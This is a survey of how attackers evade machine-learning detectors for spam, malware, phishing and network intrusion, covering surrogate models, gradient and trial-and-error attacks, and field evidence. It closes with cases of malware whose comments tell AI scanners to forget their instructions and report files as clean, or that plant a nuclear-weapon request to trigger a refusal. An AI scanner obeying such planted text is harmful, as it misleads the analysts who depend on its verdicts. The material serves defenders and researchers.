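*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to detectors with curved boundaries, as long as either the flagged region or the passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This includes some detectors that learn what normal items look like and flag anything too far away. The number of tests needed to map such a boundary in full can grow exponentially with the number of features, but an attacker can find one small change that crosses it without exponentially many tests.

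Their attacker keeps an upper bound on the minimum cost, at which some item passes, and a lower bound, at which none does, and repeatedly tests a cost in between. If the upper bound starts at 1,000 times the lower, seven rounds bring the two within 10% of each other, though each round may need many tests when there are many features. Both proofs assume that the detector does not change and that the attacker can build a real item with any list of feature values. The second assumption is often false for malware, because many combinations of features match no working program.

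### Surrogate models and why evasions transfer

Attackers who can submit few or no items to a detector can train their own, called a surrogate model, and practise on that. They can train it on data similar to the real detector's, or collect the real detector's outputs and use them as labels. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a small neural network trained the second way learned to imitate a malware detector built from 200 decision trees.

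An evasion prepared on a surrogate often works on the real detector because both have learned many of the same patterns. For example, the surrogate could be a copy of the toy filter that a sender trains on a different collection of mail.

| Word | Weight in the real filter | Weight in the sender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| prize | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| click | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| meeting | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| regards | −0.9 | −1.1 |
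| Total | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The copy's weights all differ from the real filter's, but "prize" is typical of spam and "meeting" is typical of office mail in both collections, so the same message gets past both filters. It only narrowly passes the real one, so a careful sender would allow for the differences by adding more harmless words until the copy gave a much lower score.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines success. For small changes to an item, their analysis comes down to roughly this:

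drop in the real detector's score ≈ size of the change × sensitivity of the real detector × cos θ

Sensitivity is the largest change in score that an input change of a given size can cause. The angle θ is measured between the direction of change that lowers the surrogate's score fastest and the direction that lowers the real detector's score fastest. Cos θ is 1 when the two directions are the same, in which case the attacker loses nothing by using a surrogate, and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the evasion has no effect. For the two toy filters, cos θ is about 0.99.

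In tests on Android malware, faces and handwritten digits, Demontis and colleagues also found that simple surrogates tend to work better than complex ones. A complex model's score rises and falls irregularly, so an attack may settle at a low score that exists only in that model. But *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises internet traffic from censors' detectors, got better results with the more complex of two surrogates. The simpler one responded mainly to short-range patterns in the traffic, so disguises prepared on it did little to fool detectors that relied on longer-range patterns.

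Nasr and colleagues measured how much protection Gmail would get from retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret. With ten bytes changed, evasions prepared on one copy fooled a separately trained copy 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the model itself. But when they prepared each evasion against many copies at once, the success rate rose to nearly 90% again. A change that fools many separately trained copies probably exploits something they all learned, which the secret copy is likely to have learned too.

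A surrogate also makes each test on the real detector more useful. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program on surrogates to decide which changes to make to Android malware and when a file was worth submitting. The program then attacked detectors that returned only a verdict, and succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. The learned strategy carried over to other detectors much better than the individual files that had fooled the surrogate did.

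### Learning from what gets blocked

The attacker with the least access has no copy of the detector, no test account and no data for a surrogate. They can only launch real attacks and see which ones work. Lowd and Meek discuss an early proposal in which a spammer sends thousands of messages, each with a few random words, and reuses the words from those that get through. But if the filter blocks every message, the spammer learns almost nothing. Each failure also wastes an attack and may give the defender another example to train on. Lowd and Meek left open how much an attacker could learn by observation alone.

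### Does secrecy help?

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Under what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers assume that the opponent knows the design and rely only on the secrecy of a key, which an army can replace much faster than a cipher.

Past attempts to keep detectors secret give some support to the principle. Chrome's hashed features did not stay secret, and neither did Cylance's model, which the company encrypted but shipped with the key. Publishing a design also lets friendly outsiders find its faults, as they did with Magika.

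An ordinary learned detector has no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Its weights come closest, but they reflect patterns that anyone with similar data can learn. Unlike a cipher key, which must be exact to decrypt anything, a surrogate model can produce evasions that work even if it only closely approximates the detector.

Nasr and colleagues therefore added a real key. Their version of Magika uses it to scramble a file's bytes with one round of a standard encryption method before the neural network processes them, in training and in use. They assumed an attacker who knew everything except the key and trained 512 surrogate models, each with its own key. Even with 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Google now uses this defence in Gmail. More rounds of scrambling made the model much less accurate, and the defence does not stop someone who obtains the key or can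 run a very large number of tests on Gmail itself.

Defenders can follow Kerckhoffs's principle when designing a detector and still reveal as little as possible when it is in use. Hiding scores obstructs some attacks. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attack that needed a score for every page. Of the nine phishing detectors the researchers considered, only Google's was available and returned scores. Bitdefender's TrafficLight returned only a verdict, so they tested it with pages prepared on Google's filter. Up to 81.25% of these got through, so hiding the score reduced the attack's success only slightly.

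Limiting the number of tests looks more promising, given how many Lowd and Meek's attacker needed. At 100 tests a day, their lowest median of 9,000 would take three months from a single account, and the filter would probably have been retrained by then. An attacker can open more accounts, but Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a provider may slow down or suspend an account that keeps submitting items the detector flags. In existing attacks that use only the detector's verdicts, about half of the tests are flagged, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025). Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that cut the number of flagged tests by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3, but some of these needed far more tests overall. *Rewriting the Budget* reports that such attacks need millions of unflagged tests for every hundred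 flagged ones.

Limiting the number of tests also causes problems for defenders, because ordinary users submit items too. Lei and colleagues assumed unlimited tests for this reason. Limits also do not affect an attacker who has a copy of the detector or a good surrogate.

### Does it help to know the features?

Liang and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that knowledge of a detector's features contributes most to a successful evasion. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) also cites research that found this knowledge important. An October 2026 experiment by North, Kaluskar and colleagues, reported in *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, complicates this. They studied port scanning, in which an intruder sends probes to a computer to find out which of its network services are open. They ran three learned detectors on a Raspberry Pi,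 a small, cheap computer, and the detectors caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of an ordinary scan.

The attacker was a program that learned by trial and error. For each probe it chose a type, a size and a delay, and earned a reward if the detector classified the probe as normal. One version had access to none of the detector's 154 features, another to the 20 most important, and a third to all of them. The table gives the share of probes that evaded detection in the last 50 of 500 rounds, averaged over three runs.

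| Detector | No features | 20 features | All 154 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| MLP (smaller neural network) | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

Against the decision trees, the attacker did best when it saw nothing. This program probably failed to make good use of the information within 10,000 probes, since information can't be harmful in itself to an attacker that can ignore it. The 61.9% is also an average of three runs that ranged from 37.8% to 84.2%. North and colleagues call the third version "white-box", but it saw only the values of the features, not the detector's weights. With the weights, an attacker could have calculated good probes without trial and error.

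One type of probe often got past the detectors, but an intruder would have learned nothing from it. In the logs that recorded replies, the target computer gave the same reply to all 5,940 such probes, whether the port was open or closed. The strategies also did not transfer reliably between detectors. One that the program learned on the decision trees evaded the 1D-CNN 99.8% of the time, while one it learned on the smaller neural network evaded the decision trees only 0.4% of the time.

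Hiding the features would not have protected these detectors, since the attacker that saw no features still evaded detection at least 84% of the time on average. But every version of the attacker was told whether the detector had flagged each probe, and the detector never changed. An intruder scanning someone else's network would usually have to guess whether a probe had raised an alarm, and the experiment did not test how well the attacker would learn without that feedback.

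## How can the telltale features be changed while the attack still works?

An attacker who knows what lowers a detector's score still has to decide which changes to make. Some take a minute, some take months, and some would ruin the attack. As in Lowd and Meek's analysis, the attacker wants the cheapest version that passes, but that version must also still do its job. In notation adapted from Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, the problem is:

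minimise *c(t)*, subject to *f(φ(h(z, t)))* ≤ *τ*, where *h(z, t)* still works

Here *z* is the original item, such as a phishing page, and *t* is a combination of changes the attacker can make. The altered item is *h(z, t)*, *φ* turns it into a list of feature values, *f* gives the score and *τ* is the threshold. *c(t)* measures what the attacker gives up by making the changes, such as money, time or some of the page's persuasiveness.

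### A worked example

Suppose a phishing page will pass if its score falls by 3, and the attacker can choose from three changes. Change A moves the page to a long-established web address, which lowers the score by 3 and costs 9. Change B rewords the title, which lowers the score by 2 and costs 1. Change C replaces the images, which lowers the score by 1.5 and costs 2.

| Changes | Fall in score | Cost | Does the page pass? |
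|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 | no |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | no |
| B and C | 3.5 | 3 | yes |
| A | 3 | 9 | yes |
| A and B | 5 | 10 | yes |
| A and C | 4.5 | 11 | yes |
| A, B and C | 6.5 | 12 | yes |

Combining changes B and C is the solution that takes the least effort, with a total of 3. An attacker who chose A, the most powerful single change, would need three times as much effort.

An attacker with three possible changes can try all seven combinations of them. With thirty changes there are more than a billion combinations, and real attackers may have thousands of changes to choose from, so they need methods that find a good combination without trying every one.

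Researchers often fix a budget instead and look for the lowest score the attacker can reach within it. With a budget of 12, the attacker in the example would make all three changes. Changes beyond those needed to pass aren't necessarily wasted. Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013) that a defender who adjusts the threshold slightly can catch an item that only just passes.

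### How cheap is the cheapest evasion?

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact minimum effort needed to evade detection for a public collection of 11,055 websites described by 30 features. They measured effort by how long a change takes. A change a phisher can make within a day, such as altering the page's code, counts as one unit, and a change that takes weeks, such as building up a history of visitors, counts as four. They cite earlier work that put the median phishing campaign at under 21 hours, so phishers mostly don't have time for the slow changes.

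Researchers trained four detectors, with accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%, and tested evasion on 300 phishing pages that all four had caught. The median evasion cost was 2 for every detector. At least about 80% of the changes involved three features that are quick to alter.

The more accurate detectors did not have higher evasion costs because the same low-cost changes worked against each of them. Allagan and colleagues state as a rule that if at least half of the pages a detector catches can evade it with a single change of the lowest available cost, the median evasion cost cannot be higher than that. This rule nearly restates the definition of a median, so the paper's value depends mainly on its measurements.

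Allagan and colleagues then kept only eight features, most of them slow to change. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%, but the median cost stayed at 2 because one of the eight was the page's security certificate, which is quick to replace. When they also assumed that an attacker could never make the slow features look fully legitimate, between 17% and 19% of pages could not get past three of the four detectors, though every page could still get past the fourth.

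These estimates of the attacker's effort are rough, and the data set dates from 2015. The attacker in the study could remove suspicious signs but not add harmless ones. Having both options could only make evasion easier. On the other hand, the researchers changed numbers in a table and did not have to build a page to match.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with a copy of the detector, or a good surrogate, can use the gradient of its score to find the most promising changes. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature, showing how fast the score would change if only that feature changed slightly. The attacker alters the features with the most useful slopes, recalculates the gradient for the altered item, and repeats until the score stops falling or the budget runs out. In a linear detector such as the toy spam filter, the slopes are just the weights, so they are the same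 for every item. The attacker has to recalculate them for a neural network because they differ from item to item.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tested evasion against detectors that identified malicious PDFs by counting occurrences of about 100 keywords describing a file's structure. They let the attacker add keywords but not remove any, since removing an object can corrupt the file. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker who had only a surrogate detector trained on 100 files did nearly as well.

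Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. For most malicious files, though, the network's score was almost flat, meaning that small changes made hardly any difference to it, and the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second aim:

minimise score(*x*) − *λ* × resemblance(*x*)

In this formula, *x* is the altered list of feature values. The resemblance is high when *x* is close to harmless files that the attacker has collected, and *λ* sets how much the resemblance counts. The new term gave the search a direction on the flat stretches, which made the neural networks far easier to evade. Their apparent resistance had come largely from a weakness in the attack. Against linear detectors, the new term made the attack less successful, because imitating harmless files takes more changes than following the weights.

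### Trial and error

Without a gradient, the attacker can alter an item, test it, keep the alteration if the score falls, and try again. A genetic algorithm does this with many variants at once. It keeps those with the lowest scores, mixes their changes, adds some random changes and tests the results. This works directly on real files and requires no knowledge of how the detector calculates its score. But according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), it may need more time, computing power and tests than the attacker has.

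Attackers can save tests by discarding useless changes early. Scano and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, which examine components such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code. Their program used the first six tests on each app to find which of six kinds of component affected the detector's score most. On average, this cut the number of components to consider from 14,418 to 3,080. Without this step, the attack succeeded much less often with the same number of tests.

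A simple search with a limited number of tests can find evasions almost as often as an exhaustive search. With Allagan and colleagues' full set of features, its success rate at finding evasions with a cost of 2 or less was at most eight percentage points lower.

### Imitating harmless items

Some attackers skip the search and copy what harmless items have in common. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) describes two ways to do this. In mimicry, the attacker adds content from harmless files to a malicious one. In reverse mimicry, the attacker starts with a harmless file and adds malicious content to it. Neither requires specific knowledge of the detector. Skylight Cyber's attack on Cylance used mimicry and a good guess about which harmless file to copy from.

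The amount of copied material varies widely. A spammer can add a few polite words, but an attacker who copies part of a working program must usually copy everything that part depends on too.

### Changing a list of numbers or changing a program

Researchers can run any of these searches on lists of numbers without building a file. This is called working in feature space, the set of all lists of numbers the detector could receive. Real attackers work with actual programs, pages and messages, which make up problem space.

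An image is almost the same thing as its features, because the features are the pixels, and an attacker can set any pixel to any value. A program's features are a list of numbers calculated from the file. Many different files can produce the same list, and some lists match no working file, so an attacker who has calculated the list that would best evade the detector may have no way to turn it back into a working program.

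*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, and the altered item must still do its job. It should also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs, before the item reaches the detector.

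They also proved that an evasion can exist in problem space only if one exists in feature space. The reverse does not hold unless the attacker can set every feature freely, as with pixels. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a particular program, so no method of attack can guarantee success. A success rate measured in feature space is therefore an upper limit on real attackers' success, if the test allowed every change they could make.

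Results from feature space can still be a useful guide. In *CaFA* (2025), researchers calculated evasive feature values for a real phishing page and used them to decide how to edit its address and code. The edited page got past the detector while still working and looking the same. It was one of only 11 cases they examined this way.

### Side effects

Changing one feature of a real item often changes others. For instance, an attacker who adds a function to a program may also have to add the components it relies on, and the detector may measure those as well. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as:

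new features = *x* + *δ* + *η*

where *x* is the original list, *δ* is the change the attacker wanted and *η* is everything else that changed as a consequence.

Side effects can change which solution has the lowest cost. Suppose that in the worked example the replacement images also make the page unusually large, which raises its score by 0.6. Change C now lowers the score by only 0.9, and B with C lowers it by 2.9, just short of the 3 required. The lowest-cost solution is now A, at a cost of 9. An attacker who repeatedly added the change that lowered the score most per unit of cost would choose B, then C, then A, at a total cost of 12.

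Pierazzi and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to calculate side effects in advance. Scano and colleagues showed that it is possible for at least one well-known Android detector, Drebin, whose features record whether particular components are present in an app. They built a table of which features each real change adds or removes. For a linear detector, the full effect of change *i* on the score is then:

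effect of change *i* = sum over all features *j* of *w*ⱼ × *E*ⱼᵢ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j*, and *E*ⱼᵢ is 1 if change *i* adds that feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 if it does neither. In a small example with three features, removing the feature with the most weight also added another that cancelled the gain, so the attacker did better with a different change. With a table of *E* values, an attacker can follow the gradient over real changes to an app. The table should be harder to build for detectors whose features combine many parts of a program.

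### Does the altered program still work?

No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so researchers have to run both and compare them. Scano and colleagues found that most earlier studies of Android evasion had checked only that an altered app installed or that it started without crashing. Malicious functions often run in the background, where neither check would reveal a fault, so the team ran the original and altered apps on a real phone and compared which system functions each one called.

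Scano and colleagues then re-examined Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which copies whole pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. The original code produced only four out of 100 apps for use against Drebin, and none of the four ran. After one repair, it produced all 100 and they installed properly, but none of the 50 tested ran. After a second repair, all 50 ran and at least 32 behaved as before. Of 50 apps from a different published attack, only eight still worked.

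Copying pieces of harmless apps also had large side effects. Even with the repairs, it changed an average of about 914 components in each app, compared with fewer than nine for Scano and colleagues' own method. Scano and colleagues had a rival method to promote, and some of the faults they found depended on the versions of their software tools. But an attack success rate that counts broken apps is too high, since attackers can't use malware that doesn't work.

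The risk of breaking a program is probably greater when the detector monitors its behaviour, because the attacker then has to change what the program does. In *Tarallo* (2025), which evades detectors of this kind, altered malware kept its original function in 89% of cases. Some of the other 11% may have differed by chance, since a program can behave differently from one run to the next.

### Does it have to look right?

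Researchers disagree about whether the altered code has to look plausible to an analyst. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided disguising existing code because analysts might find it suspicious. Scano and colleagues do disguise code, and argue that an attacker who has to evade a detector doesn't necessarily have to fool an analyst too. They add that nobody has tested whether analysts find copied code less suspicious than disguised code. Their argument seems to be right for malicious apps, because victims never see the code.

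A phishing page has to convince its victim. *PhishGen* (2026) found that phishing pages written by language models reproduced a brand's text 84.4% of the time but its logo only 18.2% of the time. Phishpedia, a detector that looks for copied logos, flagged just 15.5% of the working pages and missed almost all of those without a recognisable logo. GPT-4.1 usually included the logo when it imitated Facebook, and Phishpedia caught 87.5% of those pages.

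The missing logos were not a deliberate evasion, but a phisher who leaves out the logo on purpose will get more pages past this detector and probably deceive a smaller share of the people who see them. A missing or broken logo was the third most common reason for suspicion among people who judged the pages.

Attackers can change the text of a message in ways that people can read past but a filter cannot, such as misspelling "prize". Routine clean-up can undo many of these changes. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* reports a test in which an attack that altered characters within words cut a filter's accuracy from 88.96% to 2.41%, using about 78 tests per message. When the text was cleaned up first, the same filter correctly classified 406 of the 431 messages that had fooled it. Clean-up worked less well with the other four filters.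 It doesn't undo rewording, because the new words are spelled correctly.

### An experiment on Android apps

In Scano and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker submitted altered apps and saw only the resulting scores. For each of two data sets, the researchers chose 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. The attacker could combine up to 300 small changes, such as adding permissions, renaming parts of the app or encrypting the web addresses in its code, and had at most 40 tests per app. The table gives the share of apps that each detector still caught. One detector, MaMaDroid, performed so poorly on the newer apps even before the attack that the researchers left it out.

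| Detector | 2018 apps, after 10 tests | 2018 apps, after 40 tests | 2020–2022 apps, after 10 tests | 2020–2022 apps, after 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 6% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| SecSVM (hardened Drebin) | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| APIGraph | 6% | 5% | 34% | 15% |
| MaMaDroid | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The starting figure was 100% in every case. Most of the successful evasions took ten tests or fewer, while Lowd and Meek's attacker needed thousands. The comparison is not quite fair, because their attacker saw only verdicts and was also trying to keep the number of changes close to the minimum.

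These figures count every altered app that passed, whether or not it still worked. In a sample of 50, 46 behaved as before. Two of the other four also failed when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changing them, and the other two failed because of a limitation in the monitoring tool. If the same share (92%) of all the evasive apps worked, the attack success rate after 40 tests was between 78% and 92%, depending on the detector and data set. An earlier attack, AdvDroidZero, got 30% to 33% of the newer apps past the detectors with the same number of tests, and only 28 of 50 sampled apps still worked.

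The researchers also tried the attack on about 70 commercial scanners through VirusTotal, which runs a file through all of them. Each scanner normally gives only a verdict, but the number of scanners that flag a file can serve as a score. With ten tests per app, the average share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Giving the original app a new digital signature, without changing its code, lowered the share to 22%, so more than a third of the drop did not require the attack. About nine scanners on average still flagged the altered apps, but that doesn't protect a user whose phone has one of the others.

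### An experiment on phishing pages

An older experiment on web pages produced an even larger fall. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) trained six detectors using three learning methods. Half used only features of a page's code, and the other half also used features of its web address. The researchers then took 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught and allowed 36 tests for each.

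Researchers designed 14 new kinds of change to a web page, all intended to leave it looking and working exactly as before. Some added hidden content, and others replaced parts of the page's code with different code that did the same thing in a browser. The researchers' program first tried each change that needed to be made only once, and kept those that lowered the detector's score. It then repeatedly adjusted features that depend on quantities, such as the proportion of links that lead to other sites.

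With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, the detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the original pages. After 11 tests, five of the six caught fewer than half, and the sixth caught 53%. After about 30 tests, none caught any. The detectors that also used the web address did no better in the end, even though the attacker never changed the address.

The attacker had considerable help in what Montaruli and colleagues call a black-box attack. The detector returned a score after every test, and the researchers had designed the changes after studying features that phishing detectors commonly use. The detectors were research models trained on a few thousand pages, so the fall to zero may not carry over to commercial products.

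The same experiment shows how much an attack's success depends on adjusting it. Two earlier attacks from SpacePhish, a 2022 benchmark, added hidden links without testing the results, and detection rates stayed between 33% and 96%. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) used SpacePhish to test a newer detector that examines how a page's elements are nested. The detector lost some accuracy on one of the two data sets but performed well overall. Page structure may well be harder to change than individual elements, but Montaruli and colleagues' detectors also withstood most of the SpacePhish attacks, yet caught nothing once the attacker could test and adjust each page.

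## Do real attackers evade learned detectors?

The attackers in the last two experiments were researchers, who saw a score after every test and did not risk arrest. Criminals work under different constraints, and many people who run detectors professionally doubt that criminals would go to so much trouble.

### "Real attackers guess"

In July 2022, researchers and practitioners discussed the security of machine learning at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The opening talk presented a survey of how practitioners protect their learning systems, and one reply was "Why do so?" Some industry participants said that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether that was true.

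They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents involving AI systems. They found no evidence there of real incidents involving gradient calculations or the kind of altered inputs that researchers study. They then asked a well-known cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector it had deployed. In July 2022 alone, the detector scored some 9,000 phishing pages so close to its threshold that experts had to sort them by hand.

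Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues put this down to natural changes that the developers could not have predicted, which would make it drift and not evasion. From the remaining pages they took 100, and two researchers tried to infer how each had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts. These were the seven most common answers:

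| What the researchers noticed | Pages (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Some pages combined several of these. Phishers have known such tricks for decades, and nobody needs a surrogate model to blur a logo.

The paper's title is easy to misread. The phishers in this sample did cause trouble for a working detector, and with little effort, though how much trouble is less clear. Yuan and colleagues say the 100 pages bypassed the detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues say in their slides only that its classifications of them were uncertain, and the experts who sorted the pages presumably caught some.

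Apruzzese and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an attacker will choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort. Researchers usually measure how demanding an attack is by the number of tests it needs, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 tests but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

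Deployed detectors also have more parts than the models in most experiments. Facebook's spam detection system has four layers, each a mixture of learned and other methods. The top layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, including repeated testing, and few events reach the deep neural networks at the bottom. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether a learned model was involved. An attack's success rate against one model is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's chances against all four layers.

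Yuan and colleagues tested whether evasive pages still deceive people. They showed 470 people a mix of legitimate and phishing pages. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw evasive ones, including some of the 100 pages made by real phishers. Participants recognised the real phishers' evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. The researchers had also made evasive pages in four ways. Three of these deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did, but people noticed the typos added in the fourth.

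So the real phishers may have lost some victims by evading the detector, though their pages could have been less convincing for other reasons. The participants knew they were looking for phishing and saw only screenshots, without web addresses, so the study doesn't show how many people would fall for such pages in ordinary use.

### Why network intruders have a harder task

Network intrusion detectors monitor the traffic in an organisation's network and alert its security staff. The March 2026 revision of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) reviews published ways of evading these detectors and argues that many would be impractical against a real network.

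Their main reason is that an intruder gets no feedback. The detector sends its alerts to the security staff, so an outsider can't submit traffic and see how it was classified. Some papers assume that the attacker has taken control of the detector and can read its output. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that anyone with that much control could use simple trial and error, and that the organisation's problem would then lie outside its machine learning.

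An intruder can change only packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, and rarely knows which features the detector calculates from them. Many features are also hard to change. Some are yes-or-no flags, and others describe the target computer's replies, which the intruder does not write. Some features depend on each other. To make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets, an intruder must send more packets. The altered traffic may also fail, because computers discard packets with faulty headers and changing a packet's contents can break the attack it carries.

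Retraining also makes evasion harder. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on traffic recorded in 2018 and attacked them with full knowledge of the models, changing the feature values directly. Accuracy fell sharply. They then retrained the detectors on another day's traffic, which contained no evasive examples, and repeated the attack using the attacker's knowledge from the day before. All three detectors were again more than 90% accurate, and they remained about as accurate after a second retraining.

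However, that attacker prepared each evasion against a single outdated model. Daily retraining may be less of a problem for an attacker who prepares evasions against many copies at once, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail's file checker.

elShehaby and Matrawy describe three approaches that they consider more practical, each with a drawback:

- An intruder can pad packets with random data. This requires no knowledge of the detector, but it can make the traffic easier to detect.
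- An intruder can look for indirect signs of how the detector is reacting, such as slower responses. These signs also vary with ordinary network load, and collecting them means staying on the network for longer, where someone may notice.
- An intruder can train a surrogate on traffic captured from infected machines. But the study they cite for this assumed that the attacker had half of the detector's own training data.

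They still think these attacks could do serious harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise treats random changes as the most practical method and repeats that there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second, independent search.

The case against these attacks rests mostly on attackers' lack of feedback, so it is strong for network detectors. North and colleagues' port-scanning program had feedback that a real intruder would normally lack. The case is much weaker for spam filters and antivirus products, which attackers can often test themselves, as Skylight Cyber's researchers did with Cylance.

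### Messages to AI analysts

Since 2025, security companies have been finding malware that contains text addressed to AI systems. Analysts increasingly use language models to explain what suspicious files do or judge whether they are malicious. The model receives the analyst's question together with the file's contents, and it can't reliably separate instructions from material to examine. An attacker can exploit this by putting text in the file that looks like an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. This takes almost no effort and needn't affect how the malware works, because the text can go in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program.

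Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell security products and benefit when customers take a new threat seriously. StepSecurity (2026), for example, ends its analysis of one campaign by promoting its own product. These companies' reports of what a file contains are more reliable than their opinions of how much it matters, since competitors can examine the same file. A message in a file suggests that someone intended to mislead an AI system, and finding the file in a real attack shows that there was an attempt. The attempt succeeded only if a detector that would otherwise have flagged the file let it through.

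Evidence of intent to evade learned detectors is the easiest to find. Xillen Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data, is sold on Telegram, and Darktrace found "AI evasion" among the program's advertised features. This is the seller's claim, and the feature may not work.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a file that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The file contained text telling any AI system to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and the text did not work on either. The program seemed unfinished, since it only printed the data it was supposed to steal. The researchers could only speculate about the author's motives. They reported no victim, so the file is at most evidence that someone intended to evade AI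 detectors.

In the Hades campaign of June 2026, attackers put malicious code into packages on the Python Package Index, where programmers download ready-made software components. The code stole passwords and access keys and used them to spread. The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company Socket, reported 37 malicious files in 19 packages. StepSecurity found that the main file began with a message telling any language model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.

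*Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a second kind of message in the same campaign, meant to make a model refuse to read on. According to the headline, the trick worked, but StepSecurity says only that messages can mislead badly designed scanners, and names no scanner that Hades misled. Socket's researchers, quoted by SC Media, said that ordinary checks still worked and that the trick was practical against naive systems that use a language model first.

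Endor Labs reports in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) that it quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of publication. This is a vendor's account of its own performance. The warning sign it mentions was the attackers' use of a JavaScript tool that Python packages don't normally need, which had nothing to do with the message.

In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a more targeted attempt. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that downloaded further malware. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET does not identify any scanner that stopped this way, or report whether the target used an AI scanner.

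The best evidence that such messages can work comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) analysed 84 samples that Talos had collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The samples belonged to four malware families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

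This success was measured in tests, and misleading a model does not always lead to an infected computer, because other checks may still catch the file. But adding a message takes so little effort that it can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. Over 15 months, Talos found the comment from FRUITSHELL, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. They apparently thought it worth including, though they may have had no way of knowing whether it worked.

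### Why the message is itself a clue

Attackers can encrypt most of a malicious file. The attackers behind Hades encrypted sixteen parts of their program but left the message in plain text because a language model had to read it. Fetterman concludes that such messages are always detectable. The trick depends on readable text, just as malicious PDFs depend on their conserved features.

Such text is also unusual in harmless software. Programmers have little reason to tell an AI system that their script is safe, and no reason to put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in it. The comment in FRUITSHELL described the script as calculating prime numbers, but no part of the script did. An ordinary program can search for such text before any language model processes the file, and Talos finds new samples partly this way.

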